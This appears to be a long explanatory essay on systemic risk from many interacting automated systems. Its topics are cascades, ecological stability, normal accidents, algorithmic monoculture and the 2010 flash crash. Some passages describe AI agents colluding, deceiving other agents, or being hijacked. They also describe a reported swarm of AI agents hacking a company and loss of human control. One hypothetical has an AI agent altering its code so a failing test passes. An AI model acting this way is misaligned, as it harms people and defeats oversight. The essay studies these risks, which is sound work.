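# Systemic Risk from Interacting Populations of Machines Before Advanced AI

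## The claim and its terms

Systemic risk from interacting populations of machines is the possibility that many automated systems will interact in ways that damage something people depend on, such as a power grid or a payments network, even if none of the systems is very intelligent. The idea draws on finance, computer security, evolutionary biology and research on artificial intelligence (AI). Proponents argue that the usual focus on how intelligent one AI system can become overlooks dangers that arise from the number of systems and the connections between them. Critics reply that these dangers are further off, or easier to fix, than proponents suggest.

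A population of machines is a set of many automated systems, programs or devices, that act in a shared environment and affect one another. For example, navigation apps in a city's cars each send their driver around a traffic jam, and the diverted cars cause the next one. The machines need not be clever. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, uses the word "agent" for anything from a heating controller to a self-driving car. Current discussions of AI usually use the word more narrowly, for a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction, such as one that books a whole trip from a set of dates and a budget.

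Adaptation is a change in a system's behaviour in response to a change around it. A spam filter adapts when it learns to recognise a new kind of junk mail from messages users flag. If the spammers' software then rewords its messages to get past the filter, the two systems co-adapt, each changing in response to the other.

Replication means making more working copies of a system. People can do this, as when a million people install an app on their phones, or the system can do it itself. A computer worm, for example, is a program that sends copies of itself from machine to machine without needing anyone's consent.

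Advanced AI means a single AI system that matches or exceeds human experts in most intellectual work. For example, a small firm could give such a system its contracts, accounts and engineering drawings, and get expert work back on all of them. A thousand narrow programs that together did the same work would not count.

### Systemic risk, from banks to machines

The remaining term, "systemic risk", is older. According to Ozgöde's *The Emergence of Systemic Financial Risk*, the economist William Cline coined it at the onset of the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s and used it in the title of a 1984 book. In 1981 the nine largest American banks had lent developing countries more than twice the banks' own capital, most of it to Brazil and Mexico. Cline had earlier tried to predict which countries would fall behind on their payments. The question now was whether the banking system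 would survive if one did, which depended on how much the banks had lent relative to their capital.

The term "systemic risk" came out of policy discussions rather than economic theory, so people often used it without a precise meaning, as the Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009) points out. Kaufman and Scott's *What Is Systemic Risk* (2003), a common reference point, defines it as the risk of breakdown in an entire system as opposed to its individual parts. The paper finds three meanings in use. The first is a big shock that hits nearly everything at once. The second is a chain of defaults, in which Bank A defaults on Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B defaults on C. In the third, a common shock, one bank's failure leads depositors to withdraw money from other banks that look similar, even if those banks had no dealings with the failed bank.

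These differences matter for machines too. An earthquake that flattens a data centre is a big shock and has little to do with interaction. One trading program whose sales trigger another program's sales is a domino. In common exposure, which is similar to a common shock, a shared component or weakness makes many systems fail together without influencing one another, as when one faulty update stops every till in a supermarket chain. For populations of machines, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system people rely on stops working because of how its parts are connected. This definition includes common exposure, because a shared component is a kind of connection, but common exposure is weak evidence that interaction causes the damage.

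Bank failures often come in clusters, but Kaufman and Scott found little if any evidence that the insolvency of one American bank had made solvent banks insolvent. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the country, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The federal deposit insurer protected them all. Congressional staff calculated that without this protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and none would have at ten cents. The banks had kept their exposures small relative to their capital, so dense connection did not produce a cascade. However, Kaufman and Scott wrote before the 2008 crisis, which in Ozgöde's account showed that heavy borrowing and a high degree of interconnection both made the system vulnerable.

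By then the term had spread beyond finance. Limn's *Systems at risk as risk to the system* describes a 2003 report by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that used it for large-scale disasters. Severe storms, mad cow disease, major blackouts and the attacks of September 11 had prompted the report. Darius and colleagues apply the term to interacting AI and define it broadly, to include serious damage to "social values, assets or goods". Their definition covers the slow growth of political polarisation on social media as well as a blackout. The narrower definition, which requires a system to stop working, makes the claim easier to test.

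### The argument in five premises

The argument goes as follows.

1. Many machines already respond to one another.
2. Their interaction produces outcomes that nobody designed.
3. Copying with variation favours whatever spreads.
4. Such outcomes can do damage that institutions fail to correct.
5. None of this needs a generally intelligent machine.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second relies on emergent behaviour, which Darius and colleagues define as behaviour of a whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and that nobody could deduce from the components taken singly. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) apply the idea to AI agents through a thought experiment about fishing boats. A hundred boats set out, and 90 turn back when a radio warning reports whales. The other ten come home with a catch. Next time, fewer captains may heed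 the warning, although nobody set out to teach them to ignore it. Bariach and Law call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" when its interactions produce behaviour that developers cannot predict by making each agent well-behaved on its own. The thought experiment is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why good conduct in each member may not last if the shared environment rewards the opposite. Bariach and Law add that training safe individual agents remains essential.

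Premise 3 comes from evolutionary theory. If copies differ from one another and pass on their differences, the differences that help a copy get copied will become more common in later generations, whether or not they are useful to people. For example, a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain will tend to outlast one that makes no threat.

The argument depends most on premise 4, because someone can accept the first three premises in full and still think that ordinary institutions will cope. Exchanges can halt trading, security firms can issue patches, and banks can hold capital, as they did in 1984. The fifth premise comments on the other four and adds no step to the argument. Its supporters tend to argue for it from biology. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of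 the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The example shows that a simple replicator can harm a far more complex creature, but it doesn't settle whether simple software can do the same to a society with engineers in it.

Part of the argument also works without premise 3. Premises 1, 2 and 4 already imply a risk from machines that interact without copying anything, and copying is a second way harm can occur.

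### Three strengths of conclusion

The premises could support a mild or a drastic conclusion. The mildest is costly disruption, such as a market that plunges and recovers within an afternoon. A more serious one is the breakdown of a vital system. Darius and colleagues imagine a mistake in an AI-run power grid that causes a widespread blackout and halts normal life. The most drastic is a lasting loss of human control, in which people can no longer switch off, replace or redirect the machines, either because the machines' behaviour prevents it or because people could not manage without them.

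Each of these outcomes depends on a stronger version of premise 4 than the one before. Disruption only requires correction to come late. A breakdown requires it to fail while people are going without power or water, and a lasting loss of control requires it to fail permanently. No number of well-documented trading glitches would establish the last of these. The same cause can also do more or less harm depending on which system it hits. Darius and colleagues note that a coordinated virus attack could black out a power network, whereas a gas network would still have gas in its pipes, and virus scanners and backups would keep the internet from failing completely.

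### What "before advanced AI" means

"Before" can refer to a date or to a condition. Read as a date, it means the harm will arrive before anyone builds advanced AI. This reading is becoming harder to defend. In December 2025 Darius and colleagues still listed mathematical understanding among the weaknesses of large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots and agents. Within a year Shalizi and Henry Farrell, whose essay *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* rejects talk of machine gods, acknowledged that AI agents "solve major open maths problems". People can still dispute whether the best models already match experts in most intellectual work, and on the date reading the whole claim would depend on the answer.

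Read as a condition, the claim is that the harm does not require advanced AI, whether or not such a system exists. Two comparisons can test whether the risk depends on the intelligence of single machines. The first is to replace each machine with a simpler one, keeping their number and connections fixed, and see whether the harm remains. The second is to keep the machines' abilities fixed and reduce their number or connections. If the harm survives the first change but disappears with the second, it comes from the population. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, similarly propose that regulators look beyond a model's capability to the system around it.

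Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes this as good coordination rather than superhuman intelligence, but the attack also depended on what each agent could do, since 1,200 heating controllers could not have carried it out.

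### Two questions for sorting populations

Populations of machines differ in whether they adapt and whether they replicate, which gives four cases.

| | Does not replicate | Replicates |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not adapt** | Heating controllers with fixed rules | A computer worm with fixed code |
| **Adapts** | Trading programs that revise their strategies as rivals revise theirs | Digital organisms: small programs that copy themselves with errors in evolution experiments |

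An engineer can in principle predict the trouble that heating controllers will cause together, because neither their rules nor their number will have changed since the last inspection. For example, if thousands of them switch on at once after a power cut, the surge may cause another cut. Trading programs are less stable, so a test of how they behave together may be out of date once one of them changes its strategy. A worm behaves the same way every time, but it is uncertain how many copies there will be.

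Digital organisms combine both difficulties. They also show that a population can adapt even if none of its members learns. Each program may run unchanged from start to finish, but the population still changes over the generations if faulty copying produces variants and some variants leave more copies than others.

### From Butler to the present debate

The idea is older than computers. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who was living in the country and signed it "Cellarius". Butler had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving there, according to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In a mock-solemn tone, the letter argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship much faster than animals or plants ever had, and that usefulness to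 people played the part among machines that natural selection plays in nature. It also argued that machines would not need minds to become dominant, because their growing power of self-regulation would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race".

Butler wavered on replication, saying at one point that the breeding of machines would always remain in human hands and at another that machines might in time develop reproductive organs, since people had every interest in helping them do so. But the argument for machine supremacy did not depend on replication. More people spent their lives tending machines every day, and if destroying every machine had already become impossible, then, Butler wrote, the mischief was done. Butler thus reached the strong conclusion, loss of control, through dependence alone. The argument is weak because machines also depended on people, as Butler admitted,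 and people would keep some hold over machines that could not last without them.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines share an amplifying factor that earlier weapons lacked, which is that they can replicate themselves. A bomb goes off once, but "one bot can become many". Only some of the dangers Joy feared required great intelligence, notably a robot species that might follow once computers reached human level, around 2030. Joy also quoted the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler on tiny replicators that could overrun living things while being no more impressive than crabgrass. The essay quoted at length Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose crimes Joy condemned, on how people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount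 to suicide.

Joy thought the machinery for Drexler's replicators would quite likely exist within twenty years, but it did not arrive. Joy worried much less about self-replication on computer networks, since at worst it would disable a machine or take down a network. That ranking looks doubtful now that power stations and electricity meters are connected to networks.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) returned to the evolutionary strand, warning of AI systems that could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a published comment, Boudry accepted that such evolution, if uncontrolled, would be a grave threat, but called the paper's assessment of how close it is "overstated". *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious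 or irreversible damage. The principle can guide action while the timing is uncertain, but it doesn't settle whether Boudry is right about the timing.

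## How interaction can cause harm that no single machine causes

Machines that each work as intended can still cause harm together. This can happen in four main ways, which call for different remedies.

In reinforcing feedback, the effects of a machine's output come back as input and push it further in the same direction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of programs that predict house prices. If the predictions are too high, some buyers pay more. The programs then use the higher sale prices as data, and their next predictions are even higher.

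In a cascade, one failure causes another elsewhere. For example, Kolt and colleagues describe power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause more power cuts.

Common exposure, as when one faulty update stops every till in a supermarket chain, involves no influence between the machines at all.

The last mechanism is conflict or collusion between machines pursuing their own goals. Two farms' irrigation controllers conflict if they draw on the same well and each aims only to keep its own crops watered, which can run the well dry. Machines collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense, as when the pricing programs of two petrol stations both keep prices high because undercutting doesn't pay. In both cases each machine does what its owner wants, so checking the machines one at a time would find nothing wrong.

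These harms have different causes, so their remedies differ. Cutting the links between machines can stop a cascade, for example, but it does not fix a flaw that every machine already has.

### How far a cascade spreads

The size of a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. This average, m, is the reproduction number, which epidemiologists also use for infections. Suppose one machine fails. On average it causes m further failures, each of which causes m more, making m² at the next step, and so on. The expected total T, including the first failure, is

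T = 1 + m + m² + m³ + …

Multiplying both sides by m gives the same series without its first term, so mT = T − 1. Rearranging gives

T = 1/(1 − m)

as long as m is below one. If m is 0.8, the expected total is 5 failures. If m is 0.98, it is 50. Each failure causes less than a quarter more failures than before, but the total is ten times as large. An operator could therefore add connections for years with little visible effect and then see incidents grow quickly. If m is one or more, the series has no finite sum, and a cascade can continue until it runs out of machines or someone stops it.

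Most cascades are smaller than the average the formula gives. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) covers 14 years of power-line failures at a large North American utility and treats failures less than an hour apart as one cascade. Of 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped at the first step, and 0.7% reached ten or more failures. Each failure led to 0.28 more on average, so by the formula one initial failure produced about 1.4 in all.

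The reproduction number was 0.55 in cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 in the others. But a storm can bring down several lines within an hour without one failure causing another, and Dobson and colleagues warn that the method would count the later failures as consequences of the earlier ones. Some of what looks like a cascade may therefore be separate failures caused by the same weather.

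Estimates for markets also depend on the method used. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated the reproduction number of price changes, meaning how many further changes each one triggered, in a contract tied to the American stock market. It found that the number rose between 1998 and 2010, and attributed the rise to automated trading. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) allowed for slower reactions and found that the number had stayed close to one from 1998 to 2011. It also applied the earlier method to artificial data with a reproduction number of exactly one, and the method gave a lower number that rose over the years. This suggests that automation made the reactions faster without making them more numerous. A number near one doesn't mean that markets are always about to crash, since it counts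 price changes in either direction, however small.

The reproduction number depends on both the number of connections and how they are distributed. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI agents that write code. If two agents edit the same file at the same time, a mistake in one agent's work can spread to the other's. The reproduction number is then the chance that a mistake crosses an overlap, multiplied by the number of other overlaps the receiving agent has.

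Russo examined 33,105 code changes by AI agents. On average across all projects, a change overlapped with 2.6 others, but a change reached through an overlap had about 108 further overlaps. The second figure is higher because a mistake is most likely to reach the changes with the most overlaps, just as a rumour soon reaches the people with the most friends. Thirteen projects contained 42.5% of the changes. In a random network whose changes had the same numbers of overlaps as those in any one of these projects, a mistake would keep spreading even if it crossed only one overlap in twenty.

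Nobody knows how often mistakes cross. Russo tried to measure this in a pilot study with twenty pairs of changes. None produced a usable trial, so the study shows an opportunity for cascades but no actual cascades. Better agents would make fewer mistakes, and better review would stop more of them from crossing, but the overlaps would remain because they depend on the number of agents.

### When more connections make a system unstable

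In a large system, feedback runs along many paths at once. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May worked out when a community of many species would return to balance after a small disturbance. If the species affect one another at random, the community is almost certainly stable when

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is greater than one. As Jacquet et al. (2016) explain, S is the number of species, C is the probability that any two of them interact, and σ is the standard deviation of the strength of their interactions. A larger σ means that species typically affect one another more strongly. The 1 on the right is the strength with which each species returns to its normal numbers when left alone.

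About SC other species act on each species. Some raise its numbers and others lower them at random, so their effects partly cancel out and the combined effect grows with the square root of SC. If the combined effect is stronger than the species' own tendency to recover, a small disturbance grows.

The same condition can describe machines, such as trading programs that react to one another's orders. Suppose σ is 0.2 and C is 0.1. The condition becomes 0.2 × √(0.1 × S) < 1, so the market would be stable when S, the number of programs, is below about 250 and unstable above that, even if the added programs were no different from the others. Doubling the share of pairs that interact would halve the limit to 125, and halving the strength of the interactions would raise it to 1,000.

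The main objection is that real networks are not random. The Allesina Lab notes that May's result is hard to reconcile with nature, where many species live together in complex networks. *Complex systems in ecology* (Akjouj et al., 2024) lists the argument's assumptions and observes that species-rich ecosystems persist for a long time, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for those ecosystems. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) replaced the random interactions with more realistic ones and found that predator-prey links make a community more stable, while competition and mutual benefit make it less stable.

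The arrangement of the links also matters. May gave the example of a community of 12 species with 15% of the possible links between them. It is almost never stable if the links are scattered at random, but it is stable 35% of the time if they only connect species within three separate groups of four.

For machines, this objection means the formula can either overstate or understate the risk. Engineers can deliberately divide a network into separate groups, which makes it safer than the formula implies. But copies of one program tend to react in the same way, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out. If every interaction in the trading example had a strength of 0.2 in the same direction, the limit would be about 50 programs instead of 250. The formula shows that adding more machines can be enough to make a system unstable, but it can't be used to calculate a safe number for a real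 network without measuring the connections.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators depend on the models' assumptions, so they would need testing against records of how AI systems affect one another before a regulator could rely on them.

A stable system can still be harmful, because stability means only that a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance, whether or not that state was good. If the petrol stations' programs have settled on high prices, prices may return to the same high level after a one-day discount, and drivers would keep paying too much.

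### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

May's condition concerns small disturbances to a system whose connections are known, but many accidents involve connections that nobody knew about. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if designers, managers and operators do nothing seriously wrong. These systems have two properties.

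One property is complexity, which here means that parts can affect one another in ways people don't expect. For instance, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of production to warm another, so a fault in the first stage can cause trouble in the second. This makes failures hard to understand. The other property is tight coupling, which means that events follow one another quickly, with little slack and no easy substitute for a part that fails. People then have little time to work out what went wrong.

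Perrow argues that the danger comes from combining complexity with tight coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand a failure even if they cannot contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is ill, someone else can take the class. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed, including a newly installed safety device. The other three failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was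 wrong.

Perrow calls such events "normal accidents" because they are built into the system, but they are rare. Most accidents come from ordinary failures that people could have prevented. Perrow puts the Chernobyl explosion and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, in this group. Catastrophes are rarer still because many conditions have to coincide. The American government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but the other conditions, such as a crowded neighbourhood downwind, were missing.

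People can also redesign dangerous systems. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft further apart. Supporters of High Reliability Theory, a rival to Perrow's view, have more confidence in training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level of an organisation. A long record without accidents does little to settle the dispute, because Perrow also expects accidents to be rare.

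The theory applies to machines at any level of intelligence. Simple programs that react to one another within milliseconds are tightly coupled, because nobody has time to step in. Adding delays would give people that time but would make the programs slower to react.

### Failures between agents with goals

The valves and gauges at Three Mile Island had no goals. AI agents do, which adds further ways for a group to fail. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three:

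- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to act together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one version on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of moving left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two versions failed to clear a path 31 times. Models without this training failed twice. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so the mismatch probably caused the failures. A stricter test would also pair two models trained on the same rule, to check whether the training itself had made them worse at driving.

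More capable agents may solve this kind of problem by communicating. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, but they warn that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. For example, if the irrigation controllers became better at finding water, they could empty the well sooner. The harm a group does can therefore depend on its members' ability as well as their number.

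Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table are invented.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A selling agent hides a car's faults from a buying agent |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the whole group's behaviour | One agent's summary contains an error, and every agent that reads it repeats the error |
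| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice of agents, favours bad behaviour | Customers keep the negotiating agent that bluffs most |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two bidding agents keep raising their offers in response to each other |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe | Two delivery agents could save money by sharing a van, but neither can be sure that the other will pay |
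| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | One agent can find a weakness in a system and another can exploit it, but neither can do both |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers | An attacker takes over one agent and uses it to mislead the rest |

The factors overlap. Hammond and colleagues, for example, place the 2010 flash crash, a sudden plunge and recovery in American share prices, under both network effects and destabilising dynamics. They leave out risks that a single AI system would pose in much the same way, and they say little about the benefits of having many agents, such as greater robustness. The list can help find possible failures, but it doesn't show how likely each one is.

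### When a shared algorithm becomes an interaction

Common exposure and interaction can be hard to tell apart. If every lender uses the same credit score and the score is wrong about someone, every lender will turn that person down, which is an example of common exposure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can also cause harm through interaction.

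In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but both would do better if neither used it.

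Suppose there are three candidates and only one is suitable. A firm's own evaluators rank that person first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, the suitable person is equally likely to come second or third.

The chance that one of the two firms hires the suitable person is about 81% if both use their own evaluators and 80% if both use the algorithm. The evaluators do better because the second firm judges the candidates independently, whereas a firm using the same ranking repeats the first firm's mistake. But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm, because when its rival uses it, a firm has a 40% chance of hiring the suitable person with the algorithm and only 37.5% with its own evaluators.

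Now suppose that each firm has its own three candidates, one of them suitable. The algorithm then raises each firm's chance from 50% to 60%, and the harm disappears. The firms still share an algorithm, but they no longer compete for the same people. The harm in the first case therefore came from the interaction between the shared algorithm and the competition.

The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a limit on the loss in the hiring market it models and concludes that a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The size of the loss in other models remains an open question. Even when the average loss is small, some individuals can be seriously harmed, such as a good candidate whom every firm rejects.

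### How to detect an interaction effect

In a 1962 definition that Kolt and colleagues quote, Herbert Simon described a complex system as one in which the whole is more than the sum of its parts in a practical sense. Even for someone who knows the parts and how they interact, working out the behaviour of the whole is "not a trivial matter". Simon thus concedes much of what a sceptic might say, which is that "emergence" is just a name for our ignorance, and that engineers who knew enough about every machine and every connection could predict what the whole system would do.

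An outcome may surprise some observers and not others, but that doesn't affect whether interaction caused it. If the harm disappears when the same machines are disconnected from each other, as in the comparison described earlier, it depended on the interaction. If the harm remains, the cause lies in the machines themselves or in something they share.

Engineers can rarely cut the links in a working power grid to test their effect, but records provide some evidence. Dobson and colleagues calculated that if power lines failed independently, at most 0.2% of initial failures would involve two lines at almost the same moment. The actual figure was 8.4%, far too high for coincidence. This does not prove that one line brought down the other, because in more than half of the pairs the lines met at one point in the network, where a single fault in the protective equipment may disconnect both.

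Russo suggests another test, which is to repair the original fault and see whether the other failures go away. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent changes a billing program so that it wrongly leaves out the last day of each month. This causes a test to fail for a second agent, which is working on a function that counts the days in a billing period. The second agent makes the test pass by leaving out the last day too. Correcting the first agent's mistake would no longer be enough, because the fault has spread to the second function, which would still count 30 days in March.

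If the second agent had left its own code alone, its test would have failed only until someone corrected the first mistake. An error that remains after the correction is therefore good evidence that the mistake spread. If the error disappears, the mistake may still have spread, since some cascades end when someone fixes the original mistake.

Failures can also increase with the number of agents simply because human reviewers can't keep up. Russo proposes comparing software projects that have similar workloads, similar numbers of reviewers and equally careful agents, but different amounts of overlap between the agents' changes. If faults are spreading from one change to another, the project with more overlap should run into trouble at a lower workload. If the reviewers are overloaded, both projects should run into trouble at about the same workload, and adding reviewers should delay the trouble.

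## Machines that adapt to one another: trading programs, pricing programs and wiki bots

Stock exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second, so researchers can study how trading programs affect one another more closely than they can in most populations of machines. There are also detailed records of petrol prices and Wikipedia edits. These programs needed little intelligence to affect one another, but it is less clear how much harm their interaction caused.

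### The flash crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 1,000 points in minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and reported their results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The trade publication FOW described the report in detail in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

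The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By early afternoon, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price more than usual.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had made another sale at least as large, but partly by hand and over five hours.

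Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold anything for long.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
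| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The regulators called the rapid trading just before the pause a "hot potato" effect because fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth. This was dangerous because, under the 9% rule, the fund's program sold more as trading volume rose. If the fund sells 100 contracts and each changes hands once, that adds 100 to the volume and the program sells 9 more in the next minute. If each contract changes hands five times, that adds 500 and the program sells 45 more, although nobody new wants to buy. The reproduction number of this reinforcing feedback is 0.09 times the number of trades per contract. Each contract would have to change hands more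 than eleven times a minute for the loop to sustain itself, but a weaker loop could still speed up the sale.

The fall spread to ordinary shares through traders who bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Many firms' programs then shut down automatically because prices had moved so far. Some of the people in charge suspected faulty data, while others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Others sold for $100,000 because the only offers left were ones dealers had posted as a formality and never expected anyone to accept.

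Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades but let many others at very low prices stand, so some investors lost money. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, so the crash was a costly disruption rather than the breakdown of a vital system.

### Whether fast traders caused the crash

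Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, using records that identified the buying and selling accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders. Together these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

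As prices fell, the link between the fast programs' holdings and price movements stayed much the same, but it changed for slower traders who also bought and sold all day. The fast programs seem to have behaved in the crash roughly as they did on ordinary days. A regulator who had inspected any one of them earlier in the week would have had little reason to expect trouble.

The ordinary behaviour of high-frequency traders could still make a crash worse. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on the three earlier days these traders made 34% of purchases that accepted an existing offer, but 58% of the last such purchases before a price rise. They took old prices before slower traders could update them. On 6 May they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price was falling sharply. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause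 the crash but contributed to it.

The trigger is more disputed. The data company Nanex blamed delays in price feeds and a flood of orders, and argued that the fund's program had mostly waited for buyers to come to it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them. He later pleaded guilty. If his orders helped start the fall, the crash was partly caused by a person's deliberate deception.

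None of these explanations requires an intelligent machine. The fund's program followed a rule that a clerk with a calculator could have applied. Speed did matter, since clerks could not have traded 27,000 contracts among themselves in 15 seconds. The evidence for interaction is strong but incomplete, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the fast traders.

### Crashes that last less than a second

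In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for small, very fast crashes and spikes in share prices. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. A spike was a rise that met the same criteria. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market.

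Among the longer events, large moves were rarer than small ones by a predictable ratio. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier version of the work by Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, reported that this pattern broke down for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues inferred that people drop out of the market at these speeds, leaving only machines to trade.

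Their model explains why prices in such a market might jump. Each program chooses between strategies by looking at whether the price went up or down in each of the last L steps. The model has 2^(L+1) distinct strategies. Very fast programs have no time to process a long history, so L is small. If L is 3, there are 16 strategies, and with 100 programs, about six will use each one. Programs with the same strategy buy or sell together, which makes the price jump. If L is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and groups that large are rare.

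In the crowded market, the typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of programs, so four times as many programs produce swings four times as large. The same increase only doubles the swings in the uncrowded market, because many of the trades cancel out. In this model, the programs' simplicity contributes to the swings, and slower programs that used more information might make the market calmer.

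Johnson and colleagues had no records of who made each trade, and they acknowledged that such records might be needed to rule out other explanations. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) soon offered another explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They studied 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and traced 68% of them to a type of order called an intermarket sweep order. American rules protect only the best price on each exchange. A sweep order can take those prices and then trade at worse and worse prices on one exchange, even if other exchanges still have better ones.

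On 7 October 2008, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then returned to its previous level. The fall consisted of 58 trades, the last 57 of which were labelled as sweep orders. One trader selling a large block through sweep orders could produce many falls in a row without any other program reacting.

Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because spikes were as common as crashes. That is evidence against rules that apply only to falling prices, but sweep orders can push a price in either direction. The labels do not establish the cause, however, because they identify the type of order but not why someone sent it. A program could have sent a sweep order in response to another program's trade.

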